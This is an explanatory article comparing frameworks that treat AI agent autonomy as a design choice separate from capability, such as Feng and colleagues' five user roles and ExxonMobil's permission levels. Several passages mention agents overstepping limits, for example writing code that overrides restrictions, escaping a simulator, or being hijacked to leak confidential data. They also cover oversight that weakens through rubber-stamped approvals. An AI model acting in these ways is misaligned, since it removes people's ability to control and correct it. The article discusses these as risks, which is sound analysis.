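# AI agent autonomy as a deployment choice separate from capability

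## What do capability, autonomy and oversight mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions in an environment, such as running commands on a computer, editing files, searching the web or placing an order. Because a single task can involve dozens of steps, the people who build and use an agent must decide which steps it may take alone and which need a person's approval. An agent's autonomy is the extent to which it operates without its user's involvement.

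Some researchers and companies hold that an AI agent's autonomy is a setting people choose, separate from its capability, which is what it can accomplish if people let it try. On this view, an agent need not act more independently as the model inside it improves. Feng, McDonald and Zhang, three University of Washington researchers, make this case in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that developers can decide how far an agent acts alone even when its capabilities and environment are fixed. They distinguish five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

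### What counts as an agent

Researchers do not agree on how to define an AI agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey from Duke University, trace the confusion back to the 1970s and find it among the leading AI companies too. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. OpenAI's definition requires independence, so a system that checks with its user at every step would barely qualify. To ask whether autonomy is a choice, we need a definition that leaves open how much the system does alone. Feng and colleagues use a broader definition of this kind, close to the one at the head of this section.

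An agent consists of a model and the software, tools and permissions around it, so two agents with the same model can treat their users quite differently. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) describes how coding tools grew from autocomplete into agents that find their way through a repository (a project's store of code), edit files and run tests. Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks a coding agent to fix a bug that charges some customers twice. The model describes the next step in text. The software around the model turns that text into a command, runs it, and feeds the output back to the model, which then produces the next step. The agent's tools might be a search function, a file editor and a terminal for running commands. Its permissions determine which tools it may use, on which files, and when it has to ask first. Without the terminal,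 the agent could still rewrite the payment code, but it could no longer test the result. Feng and colleagues note that adding a single tool, such as one that can alter a database, creates new occasions on which an agent may seek approval.

The user is whoever makes the initial request, and Feng and colleagues allow this to be another AI agent. If the programmer gives the payment bug to a planning agent, which passes it on to the coding agent, then the planning agent is the coding agent's user. The coding agent could therefore consult its user at every turn, and so have little autonomy by their definition, without a human taking part in those exchanges.

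### Capability, agency, autonomy and oversight

For the coding agent, capability is roughly the share of bugs of a given difficulty that it manages to fix. Researchers usually measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way of scoring success. Feng and colleagues mention TheAgentCompany, which has 175 tasks modelled on the work of an employee at a software company. They criticise such tests for looking narrowly at whether an agent completes its task autonomously. This focus probably helps to blur capability and autonomy, since the usual capability score comes from an agent that ran from start to finish by itself. A score of 80 per cent measures how often the agent succeeds when nobody steps in, but not how it would do with a programmer answering its questions along the way.

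Feng and colleagues use "agency" to mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They acknowledge the objection that software cannot truly intend anything, and use "intention" loosely for whatever prompts an action. In practice, an agent's agency grows with its tools. A coding agent has little agency if it can only read the payment code, more if it has an editor and a terminal, and more again if it also holds the credentials to publish changes to the live shop. Agency differs from capability because two agents with identical tools can fix very different numbers of bugs.

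Many earlier writers used agency and autonomy as synonyms. Feng and colleagues separate the two with a pair of hypothetical agents. The first has only a calculator, but it runs continuously in the background of an application and works through large volumes of calculations unsupervised, so its agency is low and its autonomy is high. The second has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback before it continues, so its agency is higher and its autonomy is lower. For example, a coding agent that can only format code might run all day unsupervised, while the agent on the payment bug, which has a terminal and access to customer records, stops before every command.

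Under Liu and colleagues' framework for organisations that assess their own agents, an agent can be high-risk even if it has little autonomy. The framework gives separate scores, from one (low) to three (high), for the agent's autonomy, based on the level of human supervision, the range of actions it can perform, and its reach into other systems. A three on any of these puts the agent in the highest risk tier. A coding agent that can reach into third-party systems would be in that tier even if the programmer approved every command, which would give it the lowest autonomy score.

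Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement", where involvement ranges from direct control to light supervision. They adapted the definition from robotics, where autonomy means operating without a human operator for a long period. They added "designed" because they regard autonomy as something developers build in through constraints on the model and the interface.

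Oversight is what people, or systems acting for them, do to direct, check, stop or correct an agent. It can happen before the work, when the programmer edits the agent's plan; during it, when she watches the commands and halts one; or afterwards, when a colleague reads the changed lines before they reach customers. An agent can be highly autonomous and still be under a good deal of oversight, because Feng and colleagues' definition of autonomy counts only the user's involvement, and much oversight comes from elsewhere. For example, the programmer might leave the agent to work on the bug all night while a separate program blocks any command that touches customer records, and a colleague might review the result in the morning.

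### Granted and exercised autonomy

The freedom people give an agent can differ from the freedom it has in practice. Granted autonomy is the freedom that settings, instructions and rules allow. Exercised autonomy is how far the agent acts without anyone directing or effectively checking it.

Suppose the programmer sets the coding agent to show a permission prompt, a request for approval of one specific action, before each command. The agent's granted autonomy is low. She reads the first ten prompts carefully, but by the fortieth she is clicking "approve" while answering her email. The agent's exercised autonomy is now close to what it would be without prompts, although no setting has changed. Exercised autonomy can also be lower than granted autonomy. She might let the agent run any command but watch the terminal and interrupt every few minutes, or the agent might stop to ask which of two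 fixes she prefers when no rule requires it to. An agent can also exercise autonomy that nobody granted, by taking an action that no setting or instruction allowed.

Lassiter and Bent report a 2026 user study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure of their own role in working with an agent, and some misunderstood when they needed to take over. If an agent is designed to rely on a person stepping in at a certain point, and the person does not know that point has come, the agent will carry on alone or stall.

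Feng and colleagues' definition, which uses the phrase "designed to operate", is much closer to granted than to exercised autonomy. They are aware of the difference, because among the open problems for agents whose user is an approver, they ask how to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping". One can more or less read granted autonomy from a configuration file, but measuring exercised autonomy requires observing people at work, for instance by timing how long they look at a prompt before approving it, or by planting a harmful command to see whether they catch it.

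### Three claims about separability

The statement that autonomy is separable from capability can mean three different things, and evidence for one may be useless for another.

In its weakest form, the claim that autonomy is separate from capability means only that the two words have different definitions. An excellent coding agent that must ask before every command illustrates this, because it has high capability and little autonomy. But the example depends on how autonomy is defined. Lassiter and Bent treat autonomy as one of five dimensions of "agenticness" and define it as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. An agent keeps a capacity whatever its settings, so autonomy in their sense is a kind of capability. An agent that could fix a payment bug unaided has that autonomy even while a permission prompt requires it to ask first. Feng and colleagues define autonomy in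 terms of design, so in their sense it is separate from capability. Both answers follow from definitions rather than findings about agents, and some of the disagreement over whether autonomy can be separated from capability may come from the two sides using different definitions.

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that designers can keep an agent's model, tools and environment the same and change only how much the agent does alone. They support this with a worked example, describing five ways in which one agent, with one model that can operate a computer and one set of tools, might handle the same request (to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT). At the lowest level of autonomy, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search queries or summarises a report on request. At the highest, the agent delivers a finished report with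 code and figures, and the user can only read the activity log or press an emergency off-switch. These written scenarios, which Feng and colleagues present as sketches, make the claim plausible, but firmer evidence would come from real products in which someone changes a setting and the same model then works with more or less involvement from its user.

Designers can limit a capable coding agent by requiring it to ask before acting. They can also let a weak agent publish fixes to a live online shop without review, but this doesn't make its fixes any better, and a bad one could break the checkout page. Feng and colleagues seem to accept this, since their example of a less capable agent that acts autonomously has simple, well-scoped tasks.

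Showing that an agent's capability and autonomy can be set separately is weak evidence that they vary independently in actual use. Better evidence would come from tracking which settings people choose, how often they interrupt, and how closely they read what they approve as the models change. If programmers stop reading a coding agent's commands once it has been right for a month, its exercised autonomy has risen with its perceived capability, even though no designer has changed anything. Such a pattern would be compatible with everything that Feng and colleagues say about design, and they also write that capability and environment "can clearly influence autonomy".

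Usage records show only what people do, so they cannot settle how much autonomy an agent should have at a given level of capability. Suppose today's coding agent fixes 90 payment bugs in 100 and next year's fixes 99. One programmer concludes that reading every fix is now a waste of her time. Her colleague replies that the remaining mistakes will be harder to spot, and that an agent this good will soon have access to more of the shop's systems. Judging between them requires knowing how much harm a mistake does, how many mistakes a human check would catch, and who bears the loss when a customer pays twice. The last is partly a question of values.

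### Earlier scales of automation

Engineers were grading the division of work between people and machines decades before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. They paid particular attention to supervisory control, in which a machine runs by itself for short stretches while a person monitors it and occasionally steps in. Their report introduced a ten-level scale of automation. At the bottom, a person does the job. Around the middle, the computer selects an action and carries it out once the person approves, or announces it early enough for the person to stop it. At the top, the computer decides and acts, and need not tell anyone. The levels describe who chooses, who acts and who is told, but not how well the machine does the job, so a good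 autopilot and a poor one could be at the same level.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) held that designers can choose a different degree of automation for each of four kinds of function, which are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. A coding agent might read the shop's error logs and diagnose the double charge on its own, propose a fix for the programmer to choose, and leave her to publish it. Their main test for how much to automate was the effect on the performance of the people involved, since automation changes human work and can create new demands for coordination. Reliability, which is close to what researchers now measure as capability, was a secondary criterion, along with the consequences of wrong decisions. The engineering body SAE's standard J3016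 later made graded scales familiar to the public with its levels of driving automation, from none at level 0 to full automation at level 5. Liu and colleagues cite these levels as proof that such scales can anchor regulation and industry practice. Critics have long objected to placing automation on a single scale, but Feng and colleagues kept one and defined its levels by the user's remaining role instead of the work the machine takes over.

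## How do the five user roles, from operator to observer, work?

Feng and colleagues define five user roles, from the operator at level 1, who directs everything, to the observer at level 5, who can watch the agent but not steer it. At each higher level, the agent takes over decisions that the user made at the level below.

The roles depend on controls that the developer has to build. A user cannot collaborate with an agent, for instance, without some way to take over its work halfway through and hand it back.

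| User's role | Who plans and who does the work | When the agent contacts the user | Control the user keeps | Work it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (1) | The user plans; the agent does small tasks on command | When it has a suggestion, which the user must accept first | Everything | Costly, expert work; learning a skill |
| Collaborator (2) | Both plan and both work | Often, and the user contacts the agent just as often | Editing the agent's work; taking over at any point | Jobs the agent can do only in part, or that the user wants a hand in |
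| Consultant (3) | The agent does most of both | To ask for knowledge, preferences or direction | Pausing, commenting, asking for changes | Long jobs in which the user knows things the agent doesn't |
| Approver (4) | The agent | When it fails, lacks a password or reaches a risky step | Saying in advance what needs approval; accepting or refusing | Many small decisions with low stakes |
| Observer (5) | The agent | Never | Reading the activity log; an emergency off-switch | Closed test environments; material too complex for the user to help with |

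Feng and colleagues name no particular kind of work for the consultant, so that entry is an inference from their description of the role.

### One request at five levels

The roles are easiest to compare in Feng and colleagues' example, in which a user asks an agent to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The agent's model can operate a computer through the screen about as well as the computer-use model OpenAI released in 2025. The agent can also browse the web, run code and write documents, and it shares a computer with its user.

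An operator breaks the question into pieces and decides, for example, to read reports before looking for data. The agent follows along and helps with the step at hand, suggesting search terms when the user opens a search engine and completing lines of code when the user starts to chart a dataset. It may well be able to plan the whole project, but it leaves the planning to the user. Feng and colleagues recommend this role for expert work in which mistakes are serious and someone has to answer for them. It also suits people who are using the agent to get better at the task.

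When the user is a collaborator, the agent drafts a plan and the user rewrites it directly. The user hands over the reading and summarising, and keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis. Both work in parallel and put their findings in a shared document. When the agent runs into a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to do without the article. The user can take over if the agent starts going round in circles or inventing references. This agent can manage longer jobs than one working with an operator, but it may be busy when the user wants it. Feng and colleagues see reason to stop at this level when the agent may be unreliable at parts of the job, or when the user may gain something from doing them, as a language learner does from translating without help. They place OpenAI's product Operator at this level, despite its name.

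A user in the consultant role gives advice and leaves the work to the agent. In one example, an agent proposes to survey the literature, read a few works closely, write research questions and then find data to answer them. The user wants to see the questions before any data work, so the agent drops the last step. As it works, it asks the user which topics deserve more reading and checks its references with them. The user can pause the agent, comment on the draft and have it redo a step, but cannot take over. The agent therefore has to work out what the user knows and when to ask, and Feng and colleagues expect that it may need a training period with the user.

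The approver tells the agent in advance when to ask for input, for instance whenever it reaches a login screen. The agent shows its plan for information only, then chooses its own sources and datasets and ignores articles it cannot open. If an analysis tool requires an API key (a code that gives software access to a service), the agent asks for one, and reworks the analysis if the user can't supply it. This role saves the user from many small questions, and Feng and colleagues recommend it where a wrong answer to any of them would do little harm. They also warn that an agent at this level may hold its user's passwords, which makes security more of a concern.

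An observer makes the request and waits. The agent changes its plan as it reads, downloads data from government agencies and economics papers, writes the code, and revises the report several times. When something blocks it, it keeps trying or works around the problem.

### What the example shows about capability

Feng and colleagues describe five designs, each with a different level of autonomy, for an agent with the same model, tools and environment. If all five are workable, autonomy must depend on something besides capability. Hypothetical scenarios are enough to support this argument, because the designs only have to be possible.

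When an agent reaches a paywall, its response depends on the user's role. With a collaborator, the agent reports the problem and the user decides what to do. With a consultant, it asks for the missing sign-in details. With an approver, it asks for a password at the login screens the user told it about, and skips the article if it meets any other. With an observer, it has to find another way. The agent is equally good at noticing the paywall in every case, but a developer can use its instructions and interface to set who decides what happens next.

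Feng and colleagues don't compare the five reports their example would produce, so one design might produce much better work than the others. Because they start from a strong model, the example shows that a developer can hold a capable agent at a low level of autonomy, but a weaker model might never finish the observer's report. They allow for this when they write that an agent's capabilities may influence its autonomy. Capability probably limits which levels work well, and the developer then chooses among those.

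The lower levels of autonomy also require skill from the agent. An operator's agent must notice when a choice depends on the user's preferences, a consultant's agent must judge when a question is worth an interruption, and an approver's agent must recognise which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues list all of these as unsolved design problems. They conclude that strong models make better agents at every level, whereas earlier frameworks associated strong models with the higher levels. This conclusion is persuasive, and it means that a developer can't get a good consultant's agent simply by telling a weak model to ask more questions, because the model may ask the wrong ones.

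Safin and Balta (2026) adopt Feng and colleagues' five roles but doubt that developers can move between them so freely. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, a study of agents in regulated settings such as public offices, they add a five-level scale for agency and argue that the two scales constrain each other. When an agent works with less human involvement, people have fewer chances to correct its errors, so a prudent organisation has to limit what the agent can do. An agent that scans new legislation and posts summaries on an internal dashboard can run by itself because it can't alter any official record. Letting an agent file contracts by itself is much harder to justify. Safin and Balta illustrate this trade-off with a sketch instead of measurements. Their claim about which designs are sensible is compatible with Feng and colleagues' claim about which designs are possible.

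### Advice or approval

Feng and colleagues distinguish the consultant and approver roles by what the agent asks the user. In both roles, the agent does the work and stops now and then to ask something. Before writing a report, a consultant's agent might ask the user to describe what the report needs. An approver's agent has already settled on a casual document in bullet points and asks the user to confirm. An approver can only accept or refuse what the agent proposes, so only a consultant can raise something the agent never considered.

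In practice, an approver's refusal often leads to a discussion. In Feng and colleagues' scenario, an approver who rejects the bullet points can choose from other formats, which is a step towards consultation. If the approver could also type in their own format, it would be hard to say whether they were acting as an approver or a consultant.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers the programmer several roles in one prompt. According to *permission modes*, a page of the product's documentation, the agent can write a plan before it changes any code and then ask her how to proceed. Each time, she acts as an approver if she accepts the plan, as a consultant if she tells the agent what to change, or as a collaborator if she opens the plan in a text editor and rewrites it.

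A programmer who agrees to every plan without reading it is still an approver under the system's design, although she has little more influence than an observer. Feng and colleagues worry about this rubber-stamping.

### What an observer can still do

Feng and colleagues define the observer as a user who has no way to get involved in the agent's work. Suppose an observer sees in the activity log that the agent has picked the wrong dataset for its report on generative AI. An approver might have caught this when the agent asked for an API key, and a consultant could have paused the agent and told it to use different data. The observer can only let it finish or shut it down, and shutting it down also stops all its other work.

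"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" concedes that the risks of level 5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, because small errors can build up over many steps when nobody corrects them. It suggests that level 5 may be justified when the material is so complicated that a person would introduce mistakes the agent would have avoided, or when the agent works in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where its actions can't affect the outside world.

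Safin and Balta soften the observer role. Their observer monitors the agent and can intervene, like a supervisor who reviews the exceptions that an automated compliance check flags. This is a very different job from watching a log, ready to switch the agent off, so two people who both talk about "level 5" could easily mean different things. Their version also exposes a gap in the original scheme. An agent that never asks for anything but accepts a correction at any time gives its user too much control for level 5, and it doesn't fit level 4 because an approver's agent stops to ask. The OECD's four-step scale, which Lassiter and Bent describe, includes a level for such agents: systems that act on their own unless a person steps in to stop them.

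The difference between approver (level 4) and observer (level 5) may also matter less for safety than one would expect from the level numbers. Feng and colleagues give the example of a company that treats an agent's ability to earn money by itself as a warning sign. A level 5 agent that can do this looks dangerous, while a level 4 agent that can't looks safer. But they argue that the two carry similar risks if the level 4 agent needs only one click from its user to succeed.

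In June 2025, Feng and colleagues named two research projects as examples of level 5: Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which automates scientific research. Commercial products have since come close to that level. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, places Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, at levels 4 to 5. Once users have sent Comet a request, they can't easily steer it until it finishes. Comet works on the open web, not in the closed environments that Feng and colleagues had in mind.

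Staufer and colleagues also found four agents that run autonomously with no documented way to stop them. Feng and colleagues require an off-switch even for observers, so users of these agents would have less control than an observer. But Staufer and colleagues relied mainly on public documentation and didn't test the products, so the agents may have undocumented off-switches.

### Who counts as the user

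The user can also be another AI agent. Feng and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that calls on a specialised medical agent to help answer a person's question. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. These roles stay the same if the medical agent asks the chatbot to clarify something, because the chatbot made the original request.

The levels are useful for working out which agents will function together. Feng and colleagues point out that a group of only level 1 agents would get nothing done, since each would be waiting for instructions. A group of only level 5 agents might hardly communicate, which would make it hard to steer or audit. The researchers expect better results from a mix of levels, or from many level 2 agents that collaborate.

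But some of their reasons for choosing a low level apply only to people. A chatbot doesn't need to practise its skills, and nobody can hold it accountable in court. A low level can also mislead, because a medical agent that acted only on the chatbot's command would be at level 1 even if the chatbot itself worked at level 5.

Some agents have no clear user. Staufer and colleagues describe business agents that start work when an email arrives or a database record changes. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, but nobody makes a request when these agents start. The obvious candidate is the employee who set the agent up, perhaps months earlier, but that person may not know it is running.

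A person can also be closely involved with an agent's work without meaningfully having any of the five roles. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people who use AI systems in their jobs. Those in finance worked with software that approved or refused loans, and had to explain the result to customers. Such a banker is at most an observer of the decision, yet the customer holds the banker responsible for it. Lee and colleagues criticise schemes like Feng and colleagues' for concentrating on an agent and its immediate user, who may not have chosen how autonomous the system is.

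### One product at several levels

In their 2025 essay, Feng and colleagues gave each example product a single level, placing Google's research agent Gemini Deep Research at level 3 and the coding agent Devin at level 4. Staufer and colleagues, including Feng, used ranges instead, such as levels 2 to 4 for OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Within a single chat product, ordinary conversation can be at level 1 while a "deep research" feature reaches levels 3 to 5. Staufer and colleagues worry that people who do everything through one chat window may not notice when a request leads the agent to take real actions on the web.

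Breeze, an agent builder from the business software company HubSpot, has a wide range for another reason. An employee setting up a Breeze agent works with it at levels 1 to 3 and chooses which actions will need approval. Once the agent is in use and starts automatically, it can operate at level 5, where the user has almost no control.

A programmer can move through several levels within an hour. With Claude Code, she might start on the payment bug by editing the agent's plan, switch to a mode where it asks before running most commands, and later choose auto mode, where a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in her place. She can switch at any time with a keyboard shortcut, and the model that writes the code can stay the same throughout. Claude Code therefore offers the kind of choice that Feng and colleagues imagined. Besides changing permissions, auto mode prompts the model to carry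 on without stopping for clarifying questions.

Several researchers apply levels to something smaller than a whole agent. Safin and Balta apply them to single steps. If a developer adds a checkpoint, a fixed pause at which a person must review the work, the agent moves towards level 4 at that step and can stay at level 5 elsewhere. In *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026), the level depends on the task, its context and the rules of the collaboration, so one agent may have several levels. These approaches fit the idea that autonomy isn't a fixed property of a model, but they make a single level for a product much less informative. The highest level an agent can reach would be more useful, and Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body record it in "autonomy certificates".

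*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) gives an agent a separate autonomy level for each skill and sets rules for moving between levels, which schemes like Feng and colleagues' lack. To move up, the agent needs evidence that it is competent at the skill, and a person must authorise the change, so capability is necessary but not sufficient for more autonomy. If quality drops, the system moves the agent down automatically.

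People may also find it difficult to say which role they have. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) planned to use the five roles in a survey of software developers who work with coding agents. Participants in trial sessions found the role options difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a five-point scale from close human supervision to independent work by the agent. This is weak evidence against the scheme, because only three people took part and the wording of the options may have contributed to the difficulty. Still, a developer who edits the agent's plan in the morning and leaves it to run all afternoon could reasonably hesitate between collaborator and approver.

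## How do other schemes relate autonomy to capability?

Feng and colleagues treat capability as one influence on an agent's autonomy and leave the choice of level to the developer. Other researchers have linked autonomy more closely to capability, or have ranked agents by how much control people give up and hardly mentioned capability. All of them accept that people can limit a capable agent's autonomy, but they disagree about whether people can, or should, let a weak agent act on its own.

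### Levels that capability unlocks

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes grading progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Compared with adults who have the relevant skill, a "Competent" system does at least as well as the median, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A system counts as general AI if it reaches a grade on most cognitive tasks, and as narrow AI if it does so only within a narrow set of tasks.

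Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale from capability, running from level 0 (no AI) through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to AI as an agent at level 5. These names describe the AI's role, while Feng and colleagues' names describe the user's, so "consultant" has nearly opposite meanings in the two schemes. For Morris and colleagues, a consultant is an AI that does substantial work only when a person calls on it, for example to summarise documents or generate code, whereas for Feng and colleagues it is a person who advises an agent that does most of the work by itself. A programmer who has an AI model complete her code is using a level 2 consultant in Morris and colleagues' scheme but is herself a level 1 operator in Feng and colleagues' scheme.

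Morris and colleagues match each level of autonomy with the capability at which people might use it successfully. AI as a consultant becomes possible with Competent narrow AI and likely with either Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI, the lowest grade of general AI. They include Emerging AGI because such a system may be much better at some tasks than at others. AI as an agent becomes likely only with Exceptional AGI or beyond, and in 2023 they listed it as not yet unlocked.

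Morris and colleagues stress that capabilities "unlock new interaction paradigms, but do not determine them". Even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, learners will need to practise, examiners will need to test them, enthusiasts will want to drive for fun, and people may have to take over when the sensors fail in bad weather. Feng and colleagues count this framework among the earlier ones that tie strong models to higher levels of autonomy. That is a fair reading of its table pairing capability with autonomy, but it overlooks how plainly Morris and colleagues recommend lower levels of autonomy for many purposes.

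The idea that capability unlocks autonomy is a prediction about what will work, and companies can ignore it. The web browser Comet already came close to full autonomy in 2025, and it would be hard to argue that its models outperformed 99 per cent of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues could reply that Comet isn't an agent in their sense, because their level 5 assumes an AI that acts as people intend without constant oversight and knows when to consult them. Level 5 is therefore partly a measure of ability. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), a proposal for measuring self-directed behaviour in AI, describes the levels as "human deployment choices". This is mostly right, but a company can't make an agent know when to consult people just by choosing to leave it unsupervised.

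How people use a system can also affect how capable it is in practice. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert, but suspect that it is only Competent for most users because good prompts are hard to write. An organisation that wants to measure capability before choosing an interface may therefore find that the measurement depends on the interface.

### The case against full autonomy

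In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face rank agents by how much of a program's behaviour the model decides. At the lowest level, the program prints what the model produces. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a developer has written, such as whether to send a customer's email to billing or technical support. At the third, it chooses a tool and its inputs. At the fourth, a multi-step agent also decides what to do next and when to stop. At the top level, the model writes new code and runs it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks to people grow as people hand over more of these decisions.

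To support this, they gathered descriptions of agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and identified 14 values that agents might serve or harm, such as accuracy, efficiency, privacy and safety. They then considered how the benefits and risks for each value change as the model takes over more decisions. Some benefits grow because an agent that needs less guidance can help with more kinds of task, and an accurate one saves its user more time.

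Several risks grow too. A simple program that misunderstands a request gives one wrong answer, but a multi-step agent builds its later steps on the mistake. An agent with access to someone's bank account could empty it. An attacker could hijack an agent and have it send out confidential information, which could help in attacks on other people. Misplaced trust makes these risks worse, because people are more likely to believe a system's errors if it is usually right.

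Mitchell and colleagues object to the top level, full autonomy, because it weakens guardrails. At the four lower levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, stop it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code can create security holes that its developers never foresaw, and it might override a restriction meant to protect people. They find no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, so they conclude that nobody should develop it and prefer semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control.

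"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" also cites a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. This is good evidence for human checks on irreversible decisions, but it has less bearing on agents that write their own code, because a faulty warning system caused the alarm. The paper's analysis of 14 values relies on reasoned judgements and doesn't measure how often harm occurs at each level of autonomy. It is most convincing on security, where the researchers can explain exactly what developers lose at the top level.

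A model's skill barely affects its place in this ranking, so a poor model that runs its own code is at the top while a highly capable one that only answers questions is at the bottom. Skill does affect the consequences, because a more accurate agent makes fewer mistakes for its later steps to build on. Mitchell and colleagues respond to people who want AGI by arguing that, if anyone develops it, people should keep some control over it. That response assumes that high capability can exist without full autonomy, which Feng and colleagues also believe.

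It is unclear which agents they would prohibit. Their definition of full autonomy refers to systems that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels mentions only creating and running new code. The agent fixing the payment bug is therefore fully autonomous by the table, even if the programmer approves every command, but not by the definition, because her permission settings are a constraint. The definition is the more sensible reading, since under the table's wording most coding agents would be prohibited however closely people supervised them.

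Feng and colleagues' exception for closed environments is a strong reply to most of the harms on Mitchell and colleagues' list, because those harms require access to the outside world. An agent that designs imaginary power grids in a simulator can't reach a real bank account, for example. Mitchell and colleagues could answer that the simulator's isolation is itself a guardrail, and that an agent free to write any code may find a way out. The exception therefore depends on the simulator being secure. But an agent in a secure simulator is also working within a predefined constraint, so by Mitchell and colleagues' own definition it may not be fully autonomous. Outside closed environments the two groups hardly disagree, since Feng and colleagues are also wary of level 5.

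### Capability and permission at ExxonMobil

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, rate capability and autonomy separately, then use one to limit the other. They compare an agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still has to get approval. They work at ExxonMobil, which had assessed the risks of its AI projects for two years before agents exposed gaps in the process.

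| Level | Autonomous Capability Level: what the system can do | Allowed Autonomy Level: what the organisation lets it do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C1: recognise patterns and return results when called | A1, "hands on": do one bounded task each time a person invokes it |
| 2 | C2: reason well enough to help people decide | A2, "instructions on": recommend, while people do all the acting |
| 3 | C3: plan and use tools to finish a task that a person defines | A3, "eyes on": carry out several steps under supervision, with approval or a way to undo or limit the damage |
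| 4 | C4: work out how to reach a goal through an open-ended workflow | A4, "mind on": pursue a goal within fixed limits, with nobody approving the steps |
| 5 | C5: run a whole operation, monitor it and adapt | A5, "mind off": make decisions under policies that people set beforehand |

Reviewers first rate the system's capability, which sets the highest autonomy they may allow. A C3 system can have A3 at most. They then judge whether the risk is acceptable, based on how much damage the system could do, whether anyone could reverse its actions, who would be accountable and what safeguards exist. If the risk is too high, they consider a lower level, down to A1, where a person has full control. A system that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign.

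ExxonMobil applied this to an agent that finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. A supervisor agent receives requests and passes them to more specialised agents. Each of these is only C3, but together they can detect a gap, diagnose its cause and start a repair, so Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system C4. They allow it only A3, with a person monitoring the results and approving consequential actions, because some repairs reload missing data in bulk and a bad reload could corrupt systems that depend on the data. The researchers considered A3 safe enough because people can check the agent's output against the true data and undo its repairs. They say A2, where the agent would only recommend repairs, would also work, and the company could move between the two without reassessing the agent's capability.

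The other example is a system that helps engineers who review about 20,000 reports a year from oil and gas fields. It has capability level C3 but autonomy level A2, so it only advises. Its conclusions are hard to verify, and installing equipment of the wrong size in a well can't be undone.

These cases are better evidence than Feng and colleagues' written scenarios that autonomy can be set below capability, because they involve deployed systems. But there are only two, and both descriptions come from employees of the company that runs the systems. Zheng and colleagues don't report how either system would have performed at another level, so we can't tell from these cases whether the lower setting prevented any harm.

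The capability rating also depends more on design than the researchers suggest. They call capability "inherent", but one reason they give for rating the data agent below C5 is that its developers deliberately kept its reasoning chains short. The advisory system falls short of C4 partly because its supervisor follows an established workflow. If the developers changed that workflow and kept the same models, the rating might rise. The capability level therefore already reflects some choices about how freely a system can act, before reviewers decide what to allow.

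### A weak system with a narrow job

Zheng and colleagues write that a less capable system "may be granted greater freedom within a tightly constrained scope". Their table of capability levels seems to rule this out for the weakest systems, because it limits those at C1 to A1, where a system acts only when a person invokes it.

One way to reconcile the two is to read "greater freedom" as a comparison with a stronger system. Reviewers could allow a C3 agent A3 because its work is easy to reverse, and hold a C4 agent at A2 because its work isn't. The weaker agent would then have more freedom without exceeding its own limit. This reading works for the middle of the scale, but not for a C1 system, whose limit is already the lowest level.

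Feng and colleagues' unsupervised calculator agent has one tool and a simple task, which suggest a rating of C1 or perhaps C2. At A1 a person would have to start each calculation, and at A2 the agent could only make recommendations. Either rule would defeat its purpose, and letting it run alone would do little harm if nothing important depended on its results.

The problem arises because the Allowed Autonomy Levels combine how independently a system acts with how much it can affect. A1 covers a single local task and A5 covers an organisation. A system that acts with complete independence on a tiny task doesn't fit any level, because its independence matches A5 but its scope matches A1. Safin and Balta avoid this by using a separate scale for agency. ExxonMobil's reviewers could do the same, or they could judge capability against the particular task, in which case the calculator agent would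 be fully capable and the limit would no longer restrict it.

### Objections to any single scale

The two ExxonMobil scales resemble a distinction that engineers drew long before language models. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) separates a machine's self-sufficiency, its ability to take care of itself, from its self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. Neither guarantees the other. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than the agency allowed, but failure would have been so costly that a large team of engineers directed them closely. The paper calls this under-reliance, and it calls the opposite mistake, giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify, over-trust.

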